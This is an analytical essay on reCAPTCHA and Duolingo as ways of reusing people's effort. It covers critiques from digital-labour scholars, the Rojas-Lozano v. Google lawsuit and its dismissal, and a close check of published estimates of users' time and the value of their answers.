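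Volunteers are a third source of unpaid work. Distributed Proofreaders, which Charles Franks founded in 2000 to prepare texts for the free library Project Gutenberg, openly asks people to do much the same work as reCAPTCHA's visitors. A volunteer corrects a page's OCR text while looking at the scan, and other volunteers check the page in later rounds. They know what the work is for and, unlike reCAPTCHA's visitors, have the whole page as context.

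Volunteers can be fast when they care about the text. The Millions' *Crowdsourcing Translation* (2013) reported that 3,000 Russians had volunteered to proofread 46,800 pages of Tolstoy in fourteen days, or about one page per person per day. Still, reCAPTCHA's makers estimated its 2008 output at 160 books a day, or 64,000 pages, though its visitors read only the words that software had flagged as uncertain.

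Tolstoy has more admirers than a run of newspapers from 1908, but a visitor who had to pass reCAPTCHA to buy a ticket typed whatever came up. Yong guessed that most people would say no if asked to help transcribe an old book, and von Ahn and Dabbish chose a game because they did not expect volunteers to label the whole web. Requiring the transcription brought in more people but gave them less choice than volunteers have, because they could not ignore a project they disliked without losing the ticket.

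### Paying for language lessons with translations

Von Ahn's next project was a direct attempt to reuse people's effort in the same way. It began about a year and a half before his April 2011 talk, when he asked his doctoral student Severin Hacker how they could get 100 million people to translate the web into every major language for free. Too few people were bilingual, and those who were had no reason to translate for free. Their answer was Duolingo, a free website where people would learn a language by translating real sentences from the web, starting with very simple ones.

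In the talk, von Ahn said that learners would "pay with their time", which they would have had to spend learning the language anyway. The argument for reCAPTCHA was the same, since its users already had to spend time on a security test. He thought this was fairer than charging $500 for software, which most of the world could not afford. He estimated that paid translators would cost at least $50 million to translate the rest of Wikipedia into Spanish, and that 100,000 active learners could do it in five weeks.

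Software combined several people's answers, as it did in reCAPTCHA. Von Ahn told the 2011 audience that the resulting translations were as accurate as a professional's, but he told MIT Technology Review that they were better than machine translation and typically just short of professional quality.

Duolingo then found paying customers for its users' translations. The Next Web's *BuzzFeed is outsourcing its translation work to Duolingo* reported the first big contract on 14 October 2013, and CNN also signed up. BuzzFeed paid 4 cents a word, against an industry rate of 6 to 10 cents, according to Fox Business' *Duolingo Gets Users to Translate Buzzfeed Articles*. Harvard's *Lessons from Duolingo's Effort to Support Free Language Learning from Crowdsourcing* reports that 30 to 40 people translated each article.

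The Linguist reported that Duolingo's learners were producing 60 articles a day for BuzzFeed and 10 for CNN, that the company cost $500,000 a month to run, and that its owners expected a profit within the year. Those figures are inconsistent. At 4 cents a word, Duolingo had to sell 12.5 million words a month to cover its costs. At 70 articles a day, the average article would have had to be about 6,000 words long, much longer than the lists BuzzFeed was best known for.

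Von Ahn later explained to Ferriss (2022), in *Luis von Ahn, Co-Founder and CEO of Duolingo*, why Duolingo stopped its translation work. It brought in only thousands of dollars. Somebody could always translate more cheaply, and computers were improving, though in 2011 he had expected machine translation to stay inadequate for another 15 to 20 years. Above all, because the money came from translation, his staff were spending their time cleaning up translations when they wanted to improve the teaching. He guessed that the decision came in about 2013, but it must have been later or more gradual. Duolingo Wiki's *Immersion*, a fan-written page, says he announced the end of development in June 2015 and the feature was removed in January 2017. Duolingo turned to advertisements and subscriptions instead.

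Competition would have hurt any translation company, but his last reason bears on the reuse argument itself. In reCAPTCHA, reading a distorted word was both the security test and the useful work. A language lesson and a translation job overlap much less. A learner who keeps getting the past tense wrong needs more practice with it, but CNN needed that morning's news translated, whatever grammar it contained. By the time of the contracts, Duolingo was offering the articles as extra practice at the end of a lesson, so translating them took additional time, and a bored learner could close the page.

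### What the argument depends on

Unlike a Duolingo lesson, which was worth taking without the translations, a CAPTCHA has no value of its own to the person solving it. The reuse argument therefore works only while the website needs the test anyway. Tracy Alloway, one of the hosts of Odd Lots, asked von Ahn why a site that could verify people some other way wouldn't keep the puzzles for the free labour. He agreed that the answers were probably training AI, but said that a test computers could pass would not be a good security mechanism and that websites would stop using it. That is plausible for website owners, who want to keep bots out, but a CAPTCHA operator that also collects the answers has a reason to keep the test going for longer.

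The useful task must also add no time, and whether it did depends largely on what reCAPTCHA is compared with. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues compared it with a conventional test of random letters, which people read more slowly than English words. But the control word was the only one used to check that a visitor was human, and it was already harder to guess than the usual standard required. A site could therefore have shown that word alone and let visitors through sooner. Instead, reCAPTCHA used the time saved by switching to real words to get a second word typed. Some visitors did have to type unknown words to keep up the supply of control words, but not everybody on every visit, and Google later gave one-word tests to visitors it trusted.

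The claim about waste does not depend on who benefits, because ten seconds that would have produced nothing are just as well used if a private company gets the answer. But von Ahn also wanted to use the effort for "something that is good for humanity", and for that the public has to be able to use what it typed. The Internet Archive was a non-profit library, the Times was paying for a transcript of its own back issues, and Google added the words to its own book and news search. A visitor could not tell from the two words on the screen which of them would get the answer.

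## The case that reCAPTCHA took unpaid and undisclosed work

Six months before reCAPTCHA launched, *hijacking intelligence* (2006), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, warned of something very like it. The post predicted that as human judgement became more valuable, companies would cut work into small chunks and put it in the way of people who wanted something else. Spammers were already doing this with CAPTCHAs on pornography sites. The post suggested that reputable companies would tell users what the work was for, while others would turn them into "momentary, but unwitting, employees".

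Critics object that reCAPTCHA's operators took people's work without paying them, telling them about it or letting them decline. Von Ahn answered such objections by saying that people would have spent the ten seconds anyway, but typing a word can be work even if it takes no extra time.

### Digital labour theory

In *No CAPTCHA*, published two days after Google introduced the checkbox in December 2014, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2014) called it a ruse for extracting free labour. He compared the new image puzzles with tasks on Mechanical Turk, where workers were paid and had begun to organise. He asked whether people who solved CAPTCHAs would ever organise too, which seems unlikely if they don't know they are working.

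Casilli was writing in the field of "digital labour", meaning online activity that produces value for somebody, whether or not the people doing it think of it as work. Tiziana Terranova's 2000 essay on "free labour" is an early landmark. Her examples, as Casilli recounts, included building websites, modifying software and taking part in mailing lists. She described this activity as "enjoyed and exploited", because people did it willingly and companies profited from it. The ESP Game fits that description well, but reCAPTCHA fits only part of it, because few people enjoyed the test and nobody volunteered for it. Avanesi and Teurlings (2022), in *“I'm Not a Robot,” or am I?*, therefore treat it as a more specific case, in which a website makes people do a small task before they can go on.

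Legal scholars were worried too. Zittrain (2008), in *Ubiquitous Human Computing*, examined what might happen once networks could supply "fungible networked brainpower", or thinking done by interchangeable people. On his project's blog, elisabeth (2009) wrote that one of the main concerns was that traditional labour law might not protect people who worked this way.

Ekbia and Nardi, in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, contrast ordinary automation, which is meant to keep people out of a process, with "heteromation", in which systems push critical steps back onto their users. Their later book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, defines it as the extraction of economic value from cheap or free labour in computer networks. reCAPTCHA is a close match because OCR did most of the reading that typists used to do, and the operator passed the words OCR could not read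 to members of the public without paying them.

Mühlhoff (2019) describes in *Human-aided artificial intelligence* how companies get people to do these steps. They can turn the task into a game, build on social habits such as tagging friends in photographs, offer discounts in return for data, or pay small sums. They can also make the task a condition of something the user wants. Mühlhoff calls this "trapping and tracking", and reCAPTCHA is his prototype. He argues that it works because most users do not know they are contributing and regard the service behind the test as indispensable.

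In a 2006 talk at Google, von Ahn proposed treating "all of humanity as an extremely advanced, large-scale distributed processing unit". He saw this as an opportunity, and Yong admired the idea in 2008, comparing human processing power to electricity or gas that people could conserve. Mühlhoff, who quotes the talk, sees a relation of power in which people become parts of a machine that somebody else owns.

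He mistakenly cites the 2008 *Science* paper for the claim that reCAPTCHA reused answers as training data for deep learning. The method in that paper only completed transcripts. His argument about labour still holds, because transcribing a newspaper is work whether or not a program later learns from the result.

Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, classes reCAPTCHA as "consumer work", along with self-service checkouts and furniture that customers assemble themselves. In each case a company hands its customers a job that employees used to do. He also draws on feminist arguments about housework, which produced value for centuries without counting as real work. His book *Waiting for Robots* (English edition 2025) lists people proving they are not robots alongside Uber drivers and Mechanical Turk workers.

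If clicking on a search result is labour, as Mühlhoff holds, then almost everything people do online is labour, and calling something labour no longer helps us decide who owes what to whom. reCAPTCHA is a better example of unpaid labour than most because there was a market for its product. Archives paid typists to produce the same kind of transcripts, and von Ahn's group measured reCAPTCHA's output by the number of typists needed to match it.

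Avanesi and Teurlings also address the objection that there can be no labour relation without a wage. Some Marxist writers hold that users of free websites are an audience and that the site charges advertisers rent for access to them. Avanesi and Teurlings respond by pointing to the putting-out system of early capitalism, in which merchants gave raw materials to people working at home and sold the finished goods. The merchants profited from other people's work without employing anyone in a factory. The comparison fits in that the work was scattered in both cases, but merchants paid for each finished piece, whereas reCAPTCHA's operators paid its users nothing.

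### No pay, no disclosure, no way to refuse

The New York Times paid for its transcripts, but the people who typed them received none of the money. While Carnegie Mellon ran reCAPTCHA, it could be defended on the grounds that many of the answers went to a non-profit library. That defence became harder to make after Google bought the service in 2009. Google could profit without selling the transcripts. Avanesi and Teurlings describe how the answers improve Google's services, which then attract more people, and Google sells advertisers access to those people. Cordite repeats an estimate that people did 819 million hours of unpaid labour in total.

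The sale also made the purpose of the test harder to follow. Grafik's *synthetic assistants* quotes the slogan "stop spam, read books" from Google's promotional text. The slogan was a fair summary of the university project, but it left out the house numbers that Google began showing in 2012 and who would keep the answers.

Visitors could ask for different words or leave the site, but they could not ask for a test without any transcription. Avanesi and Teurlings compare this with a worker's freedom to turn down a job, which means little to somebody who has only their labour to sell. The comparison is too strong for most visits, since a person who gives up on a concert ticket still has an income. But refusing became harder under Google, which put the test on the sign-up page for its own email service and offered it to other sites. Anyone who objected to working for Google would have had trouble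 avoiding reCAPTCHA. By October 2020, according to Avanesi and Teurlings, its later versions were on 46.5% of the 10,000 most visited websites, about twice the share in 2018.

The lack of pay is a fairly weak complaint by itself. It becomes much stronger when people do not know about the work or cannot refuse it. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders are also unpaid, but they know what they are doing and can stop whenever they like, so it is hard to say that anyone has wronged them. reCAPTCHA's visitors would have been in nearly the same position if they had been told plainly about the second word and allowed to skip it. Google could have offered this, because it already gave one-word tests to visitors it trusted.

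### What visitors were told

Operators did publish the purpose of reCAPTCHA, but visitors saw less of it than website owners and newspaper readers did.

| Version | What the visitor saw | What the operator published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| v1 under Carnegie Mellon, 2007–2009 | Two words, with a button that explained the project | University notices and the *Science* paper described the transcription of books and newspapers |
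| v1 under Google, 2009–2018 | Two words, sometimes a house number; some prompts gave only security as the reason | The 2009 announcement named books and newspapers; statements to reporters in 2012 mentioned Street View |
| v2, from 2014 | A checkbox, sometimes a puzzle, and links to Google's general terms and privacy policy | The product page told website owners that answers helped to digitise text, annotate images and build machine-learning datasets |
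| v3, from 2018 | A logo with the same links, and no puzzle | Terms for website owners described the collection of data about visitors' hardware and software |

The button in v1 did disclose the work, but only to people curious enough to click it while trying to pass a security test. Most apparently were not, and even admirers of the project assumed that users were unaware. Yong called the project a fantastic idea and, in the same sentence, called its users "unwitting satellite processors". The evidence that users were unaware comes from journalists' impressions, not surveys, but these journalists did not object to the project.

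Some of Google's prompts were less informative than the project's slogan. In one, Google told users that the test was "necessary to prevent automated signups", and in others it asked them to prove they were not robots. This was accurate for the test as a whole and for the control word, but misleading about the other word, which Google could not use to check anybody because it did not know the answer.

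Google explained reCAPTCHA v2 and v3 most fully to website owners. Avanesi and Teurlings found that anyone installing the software had to acknowledge that it collected "hardware and software information" and sent it to Google for analysis. In the same terms, Google promised that the data would "not be used for personalized advertising by Google". Visitors got only links to Google's general policies, which had no section on reCAPTCHA.

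Avanesi and Teurlings suspect that the data supported Google's advertising anyway, by confirming that its audience was human and by linking the different browsers one person used. They rely partly on how the software behaved. For example, a visitor needed a Google cookie at least nine days old to avoid a puzzle. But an old cookie is also evidence that a visitor is not a new bot, so this behaviour fits Google's stated purpose just as well.

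### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who lived in Massachusetts, had to type two words to open a Gmail account in August 2014. She sued Google in Massachusetts on 22 January 2015, arguing that the unknown word had no security purpose and that Google profited from her answer without telling her.

She was right about her own visit, although unknown words helped security a little by maintaining the supply of control words.

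Rojas-Lozano wanted to represent everyone who had answered a reCAPTCHA on any website while living in Massachusetts, and everyone in the United States who had answered one to use a Google service. She asked for damages, which could be doubled or tripled, and for Google to hand over what it had gained.

#### The transfer to California

Gmail's terms of service required all claims "arising out of or relating to" Google's services to be brought in the courts of Santa Clara County, California. Rojas-Lozano replied that she had accepted those terms for Gmail and was suing over reCAPTCHA. On 12 August 2015, Judge Mark Mastroianni rejected her argument because she had to pass the reCAPTCHA test to get the Gmail account, and he transferred the case.

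The legal scholar Eric Goldman pointed out in a blog post, *Gmail Terms of Service Apply to reCAPTCHA During Account Formation*, that the test came before the button for accepting the terms, so users did the disputed typing before they had agreed to anything. He thought the court had been generous to Google. His screenshot of the sign-up page, from May 2015, shows a single number to type, so by then at least some new users were not getting a second word.

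#### The dismissal

Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley heard the case in San Francisco with both sides' consent and dismissed it on 3 February 2016 (*Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*; Corley, 2016). When deciding whether to dismiss a case this way, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Corley held that Massachusetts law did not apply because the terms of service specified California law, which left claims under two California consumer laws and a claim that Google had unjustly enriched itself.

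The Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits certain misleading practices in the sale or lease of goods and services. Leaving out a fact can break the law only if the fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable consumer would consider it important to their decision. Rojas-Lozano had not said that she would have refused to type the word if she had known what it was for. She had not even described the wording of the prompt on her screen. Corley therefore found no material omission. Corley also found no reliance, because nothing suggested that the missing information had affected what Rojas-Lozano did.

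Corley found no damages. "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage," she wrote, and no reasonable consumer would expect payment for the few seconds it takes to type a second word. She cited, for comparison, a 1946 Supreme Court wage decision that allowed employers to disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond scheduled hours.

That comparison is rather loose. The 1946 rule concerned small amounts of extra work added to a paid shift, and reCAPTCHA's users had no paid shift. In 2018 the California Supreme Court also declined to apply the federal rule in a case Corley had mentioned in a footnote, about a Starbucks employee who regularly spent several unpaid minutes closing the shop. This would not have saved Rojas-Lozano's claim, because Corley separately held that the Californian wage laws she relied on protected only employees, and she was not Google's employee.

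Another obstacle was that the Act covers only goods and services. Goods are tangible things that people buy or lease, and reCAPTCHA plainly was not one. Rojas-Lozano argued that it was part of Gmail, which was a service. Corley replied that the two were not "intrinsically entwined", since Ticketmaster and Craigslist used reCAPTCHA too. She concluded that reCAPTCHA alone was not a service either, because it was online software that a person used once to get into a website, without the continuing updates that might make an antivirus program a service. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, on his blog, Eric Goldman remarked that the ruling created a third category of dealings with customers, outside the normal rules, and predicted that other defendants would cite it.

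Rojas-Lozano argued in Massachusetts that reCAPTCHA was separate from Gmail, and lost because the test was related to Gmail. When she then argued in California that it was part of Gmail, the court ruled against her because it was separate. Corley explained in a footnote that the rulings were consistent, since a claim can "relate to" Gmail without being about Gmail. This reading of the contract is sound, but the rulings left Rojas-Lozano bound by Gmail's terms without the protection she might have had as a Gmail customer.

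The other statute, the Unfair Competition Law, is much broader and let Corley weigh harm against benefit. She put the harm, "if any", at the few seconds needed to type one word. The benefits were a free Gmail account and improvements to Google Maps and Google Books. Rojas-Lozano argued that public policy requires people to be paid for their work, but she could not point to a law that extended this to someone typing a word to get a free service. She also had to show that she had lost money or property, and Corley found that she had not. The unjust-enrichment claim failed because it depended on the same omission.

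#### No second attempt

Judges normally let a plaintiff amend a complaint unless no new facts could save it. Corley did not let Rojas-Lozano amend hers, because Californian law would still apply under the terms of service and reCAPTCHA would still be neither a good nor a service. At the hearing in December 2015, Rojas-Lozano's lawyer had also admitted that he had never asked her whether she would have typed the word if she had known its purpose. Corley wrote that the lawyer should have asked before suing in two states, and that it "defies common sense" to think she would have refused.

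The court entered judgment for Google the same afternoon. PacerMonitor's copy of the docket, last checked ten days later, lists nothing after the judgment, but the plaintiff had thirty days to appeal.

### What the ruling left open

Corley decided that this complaint did not describe a breach of the laws it cited. She assumed for the sake of argument that Google had not told users about the second word. No one established what had happened to Rojas-Lozano's answer. By 2014 Google's software could read even the hardest reCAPTCHA words, so Google may not have needed her help.

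Corley came closest to judging fairness when she weighed harm against benefit, but she considered only one word, typed once, by a person who got a free account. The critics' argument is about the total across all users. Class actions are meant to deal with this situation, where many people each lose too little to sue alone. But they can only add up losses that the law recognises, and Corley found none.

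The reliance test also poorly fits the complaint about refusal. It works well for purchases, because a shopper who learns that a phone has hidden software can buy another phone. A person who learned that Google was using the second word could only type it or go without the account. Almost everyone would type it, as Corley said. That could mean they didn't mind, or that they minded but had no choice, and the legal test treats both the same way.

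### Whether users got a fair return

Corley gave much the same reasons a defender of reCAPTCHA would give outside court. Users received a free account, they and everyone else got better free services, and the purpose of the test was public knowledge.

Gmail users got a valuable account for free, so Google could reasonably ask them for a few seconds of typing in return. Goldman adds that two parties to an exchange rarely gain equally, and that the law does not require them to. But most of the sites using reCAPTCHA did not belong to Google. Someone buying a concert ticket from Ticketmaster paid Ticketmaster for it and also typed a word for Google. In return, Google gave Ticketmaster free security software. The buyer gained only indirectly, if the test kept ticket-buying bots away, and the control word alone could have done that.

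Even for Gmail, users could agree to type the second word in exchange for the service only if they knew about the exchange. A user who thought both words were for security had no reason to think she was giving anything in return. This answer to the complaint about pay therefore depends on an answer to the complaint about disclosure.

Better services are a real benefit too, but they are poor compensation for the work because they also went to millions of people who never solved a reCAPTCHA. Someone who typed hundreds of words but never opened Google Books got nothing from it. The argument that better services make up for unpaid work is strongest when people make small contributions to something everybody can use, which describes the Internet Archive better than Google's advertising business.

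Von Ahn and Google did not hide the project, but only a small fraction of the people who typed the words read *Science* or Google's blog, where they explained its purpose. The prompts on the sign-up page gave only the security reason. Google could have added a sentence there saying that one word came from a scanned book and that it would keep the answer. If Corley was right that knowing this would have put nobody off, Google would have lost nothing by adding it.

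## What the work cost users and what the answers were worth

Judge Corley counted only the few seconds one person spent typing a second word, while critics more often cite the estimate of 819 million hours for all users, so both figures can be roughly right.

### The 2008 timing test

On their own website, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen users an ordinary CAPTCHA of seven random letters and another 1,000 a reCAPTCHA. The ordinary test took 13.51 seconds on average and reCAPTCHA took 13.06, with medians of 12.62 and 12.64 seconds. Two English words took about as long as seven random letters because people recognise familiar patterns in words. In a radio report carried by WVIA (2008), von Ahn gave the same answer to people who suspected that typing two things wasted more time than typing one.

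The researchers said the difference was not statistically significant, but the test was large enough to put a useful limit on any slowdown. Given how much the times varied, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from reCAPTCHA being about 1.1 seconds faster to its being about 0.2 seconds slower, so switching to reCAPTCHA added at most about a fifth of a second for the average user in this test.

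Users in countries where English is not the native language lost more time. According to a note at the end of the paper, they averaged 16.32 seconds on reCAPTCHA and 13.91 on the ordinary test, so they spent an extra 2.4 seconds, or 17% more time, reading words in a foreign language. The number of people isn't reported, but if their times varied as much as everyone else's, about 70 in each group would be enough to make the gap statistically significant. English speakers must have saved some time to bring the overall average down.

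None of this applies to the image grids. The 2008 test compared two typing tasks, whereas a grid requires people to inspect photographs and tap some of them. Most visitors to sites with v2 only tick a box, so a grid should be compared with ticking a box rather than with another typing task.

### Timing the checkbox and the grid

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, made that comparison at the University of California, Irvine. They added reCAPTCHA v2 to the pages where people created an account with the university's computing school or recovered a password. Over about 13 months they recorded 9,141 usable sessions, mostly from 3,625 identified people, nearly all of them students. The participants didn't know about the study until it was over. This improved on earlier experiments, which had paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for an account they didn't need.

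Sessions with only a checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average, and those with images took about 10.4. The average for all sessions was 3.53 seconds.

The researchers' software recorded only the time between the appearance of the test and Google's approval, not whether a session had images. Google's dashboard for website owners showed that 80% of sessions had ended at the checkbox, so the researchers assigned the fastest 80% to the checkbox and the rest to images. The dividing line fell at about five seconds, where the distribution of times had a clear dip. Some slow checkbox sessions were probably counted as image sessions, but this doesn't affect the overall average of 3.53 seconds.

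That average is probably too low for the general public. Most participants were young, many were studying computing, and most were on or near the campus network. The researchers also used Google's "easy" setting and removed 28 sessions that lasted over a minute. In an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, people took 3.1 to 4.9 seconds for the checkbox and 14 to 26 seconds for images. At those speeds, the average would be between 5 and 9 seconds if one session in five had images.

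The burden was also uneven. First-year students averaged 5.15 seconds and final-year students 2.85, mainly because 38% of the first-years' sessions fell into the image group, compared with 13% of the final-years'. Within that group, first-years and final-years both took just over ten seconds.

Afterwards, 108 of the 800 people invited filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The checkbox scored about 77 ("good") and the images scored 59 ("OK"). About 40% of people found the images annoying or very annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox, though 30% called the images pleasant. These percentages are rough because so few of those invited replied.

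### Where 819 million hours comes from

Searles and colleagues then estimated how long people had spent on reCAPTCHA worldwide. This is the source of the total that Cordite repeats.

| | v1, 2009–2014 | v2, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Years | 5 | 9 |
| Total tests | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Seconds per test | 9.8 | 3.53 |
| Hours | 497 million | 322 million |
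| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

The two columns add up to 819 million hours and $6.1 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs are doubtful.

The number of tests matters most, because halving it would halve all the other estimates. Searles and colleagues took a figure of 100 million a day from a Google help page of June 2010 and applied it to every day from 2009 to 2023, though they describe it in one place as users and in another as tests. It is plausible for 2010, since von Ahn put the worldwide total for all CAPTCHAs at 200 million a day in 2011. It is too high for early 2009, when von Ahn reported 400 million reCAPTCHAs a week, or 57 million a day. It could be much too low for later years, because more than 13 million websites had reCAPTCHA by 2023, but many of them may have been using v3, which takes none of the visitor's time. The researchers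 call their estimates "generous lower bounds", which is correct only if growth in later years outweighed both the overcount for early 2009 and the use of v3.

The time per CAPTCHA is more clearly an underestimate. The 9.8 seconds used here is a historical average for distorted text, but von Ahn's group measured 13.06 seconds for reCAPTCHA itself. With that figure, v1 would account for 662 million hours and the total would rise to 984 million. The dates also leave out v1's first two years and its last three, when many websites had not yet switched to the checkbox.

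The federal minimum wage was $7.25, not $7.50, which lowers the estimate from $6.1 billion to $5.9 billion. Applying an American wage to users all over the world is odd, but any single hourly rate would be arbitrary.

So 819 million hours is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. At von Ahn's 2011 rate of 500,000 hours a day for all CAPTCHAs, people would have spent that many hours in four and a half years.

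### Total time and added time

Von Ahn used his estimate of the total time people spent on CAPTCHAs to argue for building reCAPTCHA, while Searles and colleagues used theirs to argue for scrapping it. A total can support either argument because it includes all the time people spent proving they were human, whether or not they produced a useful answer. It is a mistake to call all of that time "free wages". In v1, the answer to one of the two words was already known. In v2, Searles and colleagues estimate that four in five sessions ended with a ticked box, which produced no label.

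To find how much extra time users spent because reCAPTCHA collected their answers, we have to subtract the time they would have spent on a test that collected none. The result depends heavily on which test that would have been. The table uses the numbers of tests and solving times from *Dazed & Confused*, except for the comparison with random letters, which comes from the 2008 experiment.

| Version | Test it is compared with | Time added by collecting answers | View it supports |
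|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Random letters | About none on average | Reused effort |
| v1 | The control word alone | Up to 250 million hours | Unpaid work |
| v2 | An equally long image puzzle with known answers | None | Reused effort |
| v2 | The checkbox alone | Up to 155 million hours | Unpaid work |

The figure of 250 million hours is based on the assumption that a second word doubled the time. It probably added less, since people had to find the text box and start typing in either case. The 155 million hours come from 65.8 billion image sessions, each about 8.5 seconds longer than ticking the checkbox. Collecting answers therefore added at most roughly 400 million hours, about half the published total, and may have added almost nothing.

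Random letters are clearly the right comparison for a website that replaced them with reCAPTCHA in 2008. The comparison became less convincing over time, because nobody knows what tests websites would have used in 2013 without reCAPTCHA. Whether labelling in v2 took extra time from users depends on why Google showed each puzzle. If only visitors its software could not confidently classify saw puzzles, they would have faced some puzzle anyway, and labelling took no extra time. But if Google also showed grids to people it had already judged to be human, it was taking 8.5 seconds from each of them just for the labels. Searles and colleagues suspect something close to this, because they think v2 offers practically no security.

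On their figures, v2 also cut the average test from 9.8 seconds to 3.53, saving people about 570 million hours over 329 billion tests. It let four-fifths of visitors through after they ticked a box, which a company that wanted only free labour would hardly have done.

### The price of an answer

Neither kind of time measures how much an answer was worth to the operator. Google could gain something from an answer that added no time for the user, and nothing from one that took ten seconds.

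In its first year, reCAPTCHA used far more human time per book than typing would have. People solved 1.2 billion tests and produced the equivalent of 17,600 books, or one book for about every 68,000 tests. At 13.06 seconds per test, each book took 247 hours. Two professional typists working at 60 words a minute could each have typed the whole book without OCR in a combined 56 hours. reCAPTCHA made sense as a way to transcribe books only because the operator didn't have to pay for people's time.

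Multiplying users' hours by a wage therefore overstates what the operator gained. If all 183 billion v1 tests had been as productive as those of the first year, they would have transcribed about 2.7 million books. Minimum-wage typists would have charged about $1.1 billion for the same work, less than a third of the $3.7 billion estimate. Real typists earn more, but many later v1 tests added nothing to any book because they had only one word or showed a house number.

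Searles and colleagues also tried to value the answers directly. They added the v1 tests to the v2 image sessions and got about 250 billion labelled items. At the $35 to $129 per 1,000 items on Google's price list for data labelling, these would be worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion "per each sale".

This treats every answer as a finished label. But each v1 word needed about 2.6 answers before the system accepted a spelling, so 183 billion tests would have produced about 71 billion words. That correction alone reduces the range to between $4.8 billion and $17.6 billion. The image sessions are harder to correct. A single grid contains several photographs and could produce several labels, but Google may already know some of the answers and may ask several people about the others. Visitors also sometimes pass after choosing a wrong picture, which Google describes as "working as intended" in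 *reCAPTCHA accepting an invalid response to a challenge*, a page for people who report bugs.

The price is a bigger problem because it comes from Google Cloud's *AI Platform Data Labeling Service*, which had people label data that customers sent in. Those customers paid for answers to questions they had chosen, about pictures they needed. A reCAPTCHA user's answer about whether a square contains a bus is not worth the same to them. The price list is also poor evidence for the researchers' claim that Google sells labelled images, because the service sold labelling work.

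Large buyers also rarely pay list prices. Clarifai, which sells labelling, charges 5 cents per image plus 5 cents per annotation, or $100 per 1,000 images with one label each. That falls within Google's range, but Clarifai offers discounts on orders of more than 500,000 annotations, and an order for 250 billion would be half a million times that threshold.

Machines can now do some of this work for less money than people. *VILA²* (2024), a paper about a model that rewrites the captions of its training images, reports that relabelling 1,000 images costs $36 on Mechanical Turk and 12 cents with the model. At 12 cents per 1,000, the 250 billion items would be worth $30 million. That price is a poor guide to the value of an answer given in 2010, when no model could have done the job, but it sets a low upper limit on what routine image labels are worth now.

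The New York Times is a better guide, because it paid for reCAPTCHA's actual output. Its chief technology officer for digital operations, Marc Frons, told the radio programme in August 2008 that the project was digitising about two years of newspapers a month. Smerity and Bhardwaj, a blogger, both report a price of $42,000 per archive year. At that price, the Times would have been paying about $84,000 a month. People were then deciphering about 120 million words a month for all of reCAPTCHA's clients. If all those words had come from the Times, it would have paid 70 cents per 1,000. If only a tenth had, it would have paid $7, a fifth of the lowest price in the estimate. The whole run from 1851 to 1980 would have cost about $5.5 million.

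Google's current charges also suggest that it doesn't value v2 answers at several cents each. According to *reCAPTCHA v2 vs v3 vs Enterprise* (Aleinikov, 2026), a website gets 10,000 free checks a month and then pays a flat $8 for up to 100,000. If a fifth of 100,000 checks led to image puzzles, the answers would be worth between $700 and $2,580 at the prices Searles and colleagues used. If Google valued them that highly, it would have good reason to keep the service free rather than risk losing them for $8. However, Google may expect websites to pay and stay, and many checks now involve no puzzle.

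### The $888 billion cookie estimate

The largest number in *Dazed & Confused*, $888 billion, is an estimate of the value of cookies, not labels. A cookie is a small file that lets a website or an advertiser recognise a browser when it returns. Searles and colleagues cite research that puts a cookie's average lifetime value at $2.70, which they multiplied by 329 billion v2 sessions.

The calculation counts every session as a new cookie. A browser that showed one reCAPTCHA a week for a year would count as 52 cookies worth $140, even if it kept the same $2.70 cookie throughout. The study's own sessions suggest that browsers usually kept their cookies, since 80% of sessions ended with a tick and an older cookie made that outcome more likely.

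The $888 billion estimate is also far too large for the market it describes, and is best ignored. It averages nearly $99 billion a year over nine years, but by the researchers' own figures, companies in the United States spent $22 billion on all third-party audience data in 2021. Even a correct count of cookies would not give Google's profit from reCAPTCHA, because a browser that has visited Google Search or YouTube may already have a Google cookie.

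### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The study appeared at a security conference in February 2025 under a new title, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik kept all the estimates and added that they were not trained in economics, so an economist would, and perhaps should, find the analysis "amateurish".

Others repeated the numbers without the warning. That same month, the University of California, Irvine ran the headline "819 Million Hours of Wasted Human Time and Billions of Dollars in Google Profits". TechSpot changed the cookie estimate to $898 billion and attributed the 819 million hours to a lawsuit against Google.

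Recent estimates are scarce. In the July 2026 Polish news article *Zmęczony udowadnianiem, że nie jesteś robotem?*, Krawczyński says the average person loses almost two hours a year to cookie banners and CAPTCHAs combined. One reCAPTCHA a day, at 3.53 seconds each, takes about 21 minutes a year, so unless people see reCAPTCHA much more often, most of the two hours must go to cookie banners or other companies' tests.

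In the same month, Bejerano (2026), in *‘Captchas’*, asked how far the answers train Google's AI, but gave no new estimate of their worth. He did report a change in Google's terms. Google used to be the "controller" of reCAPTCHA data, which in European privacy law means that it decided what the data was for. It is now a "processor", which handles data on behalf of the website. A processor has much less freedom to use personal data for its own ends, so the answers may be worth less to Google now.

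### The records that would settle it

Searles and colleagues asked Google for large-scale data on reCAPTCHA v2, but Google's legal team refused. Google certainly has some of this data, because the dashboard it gives each website owner shows how many sessions there were, how many ended at the checkbox, how many image puzzles people passed or failed, and, on busy days, the average response time. Combining these numbers across all websites would replace the figure of 100 million tests a day and the timings from a single university.

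The most useful records for measuring added time would be from v1's last years, when Google gave some visitors one word and others two. Comparing their solving times would show how much time the second word added, if the comparison allowed for Google giving the shorter test to visitors it trusted. For v2, Google would have to disclose the confidence score its software gave each visitor before showing a puzzle. If many of the people who got grids already had scores as good as those of people who only had to tick a box, the grids were there for some reason other than security.

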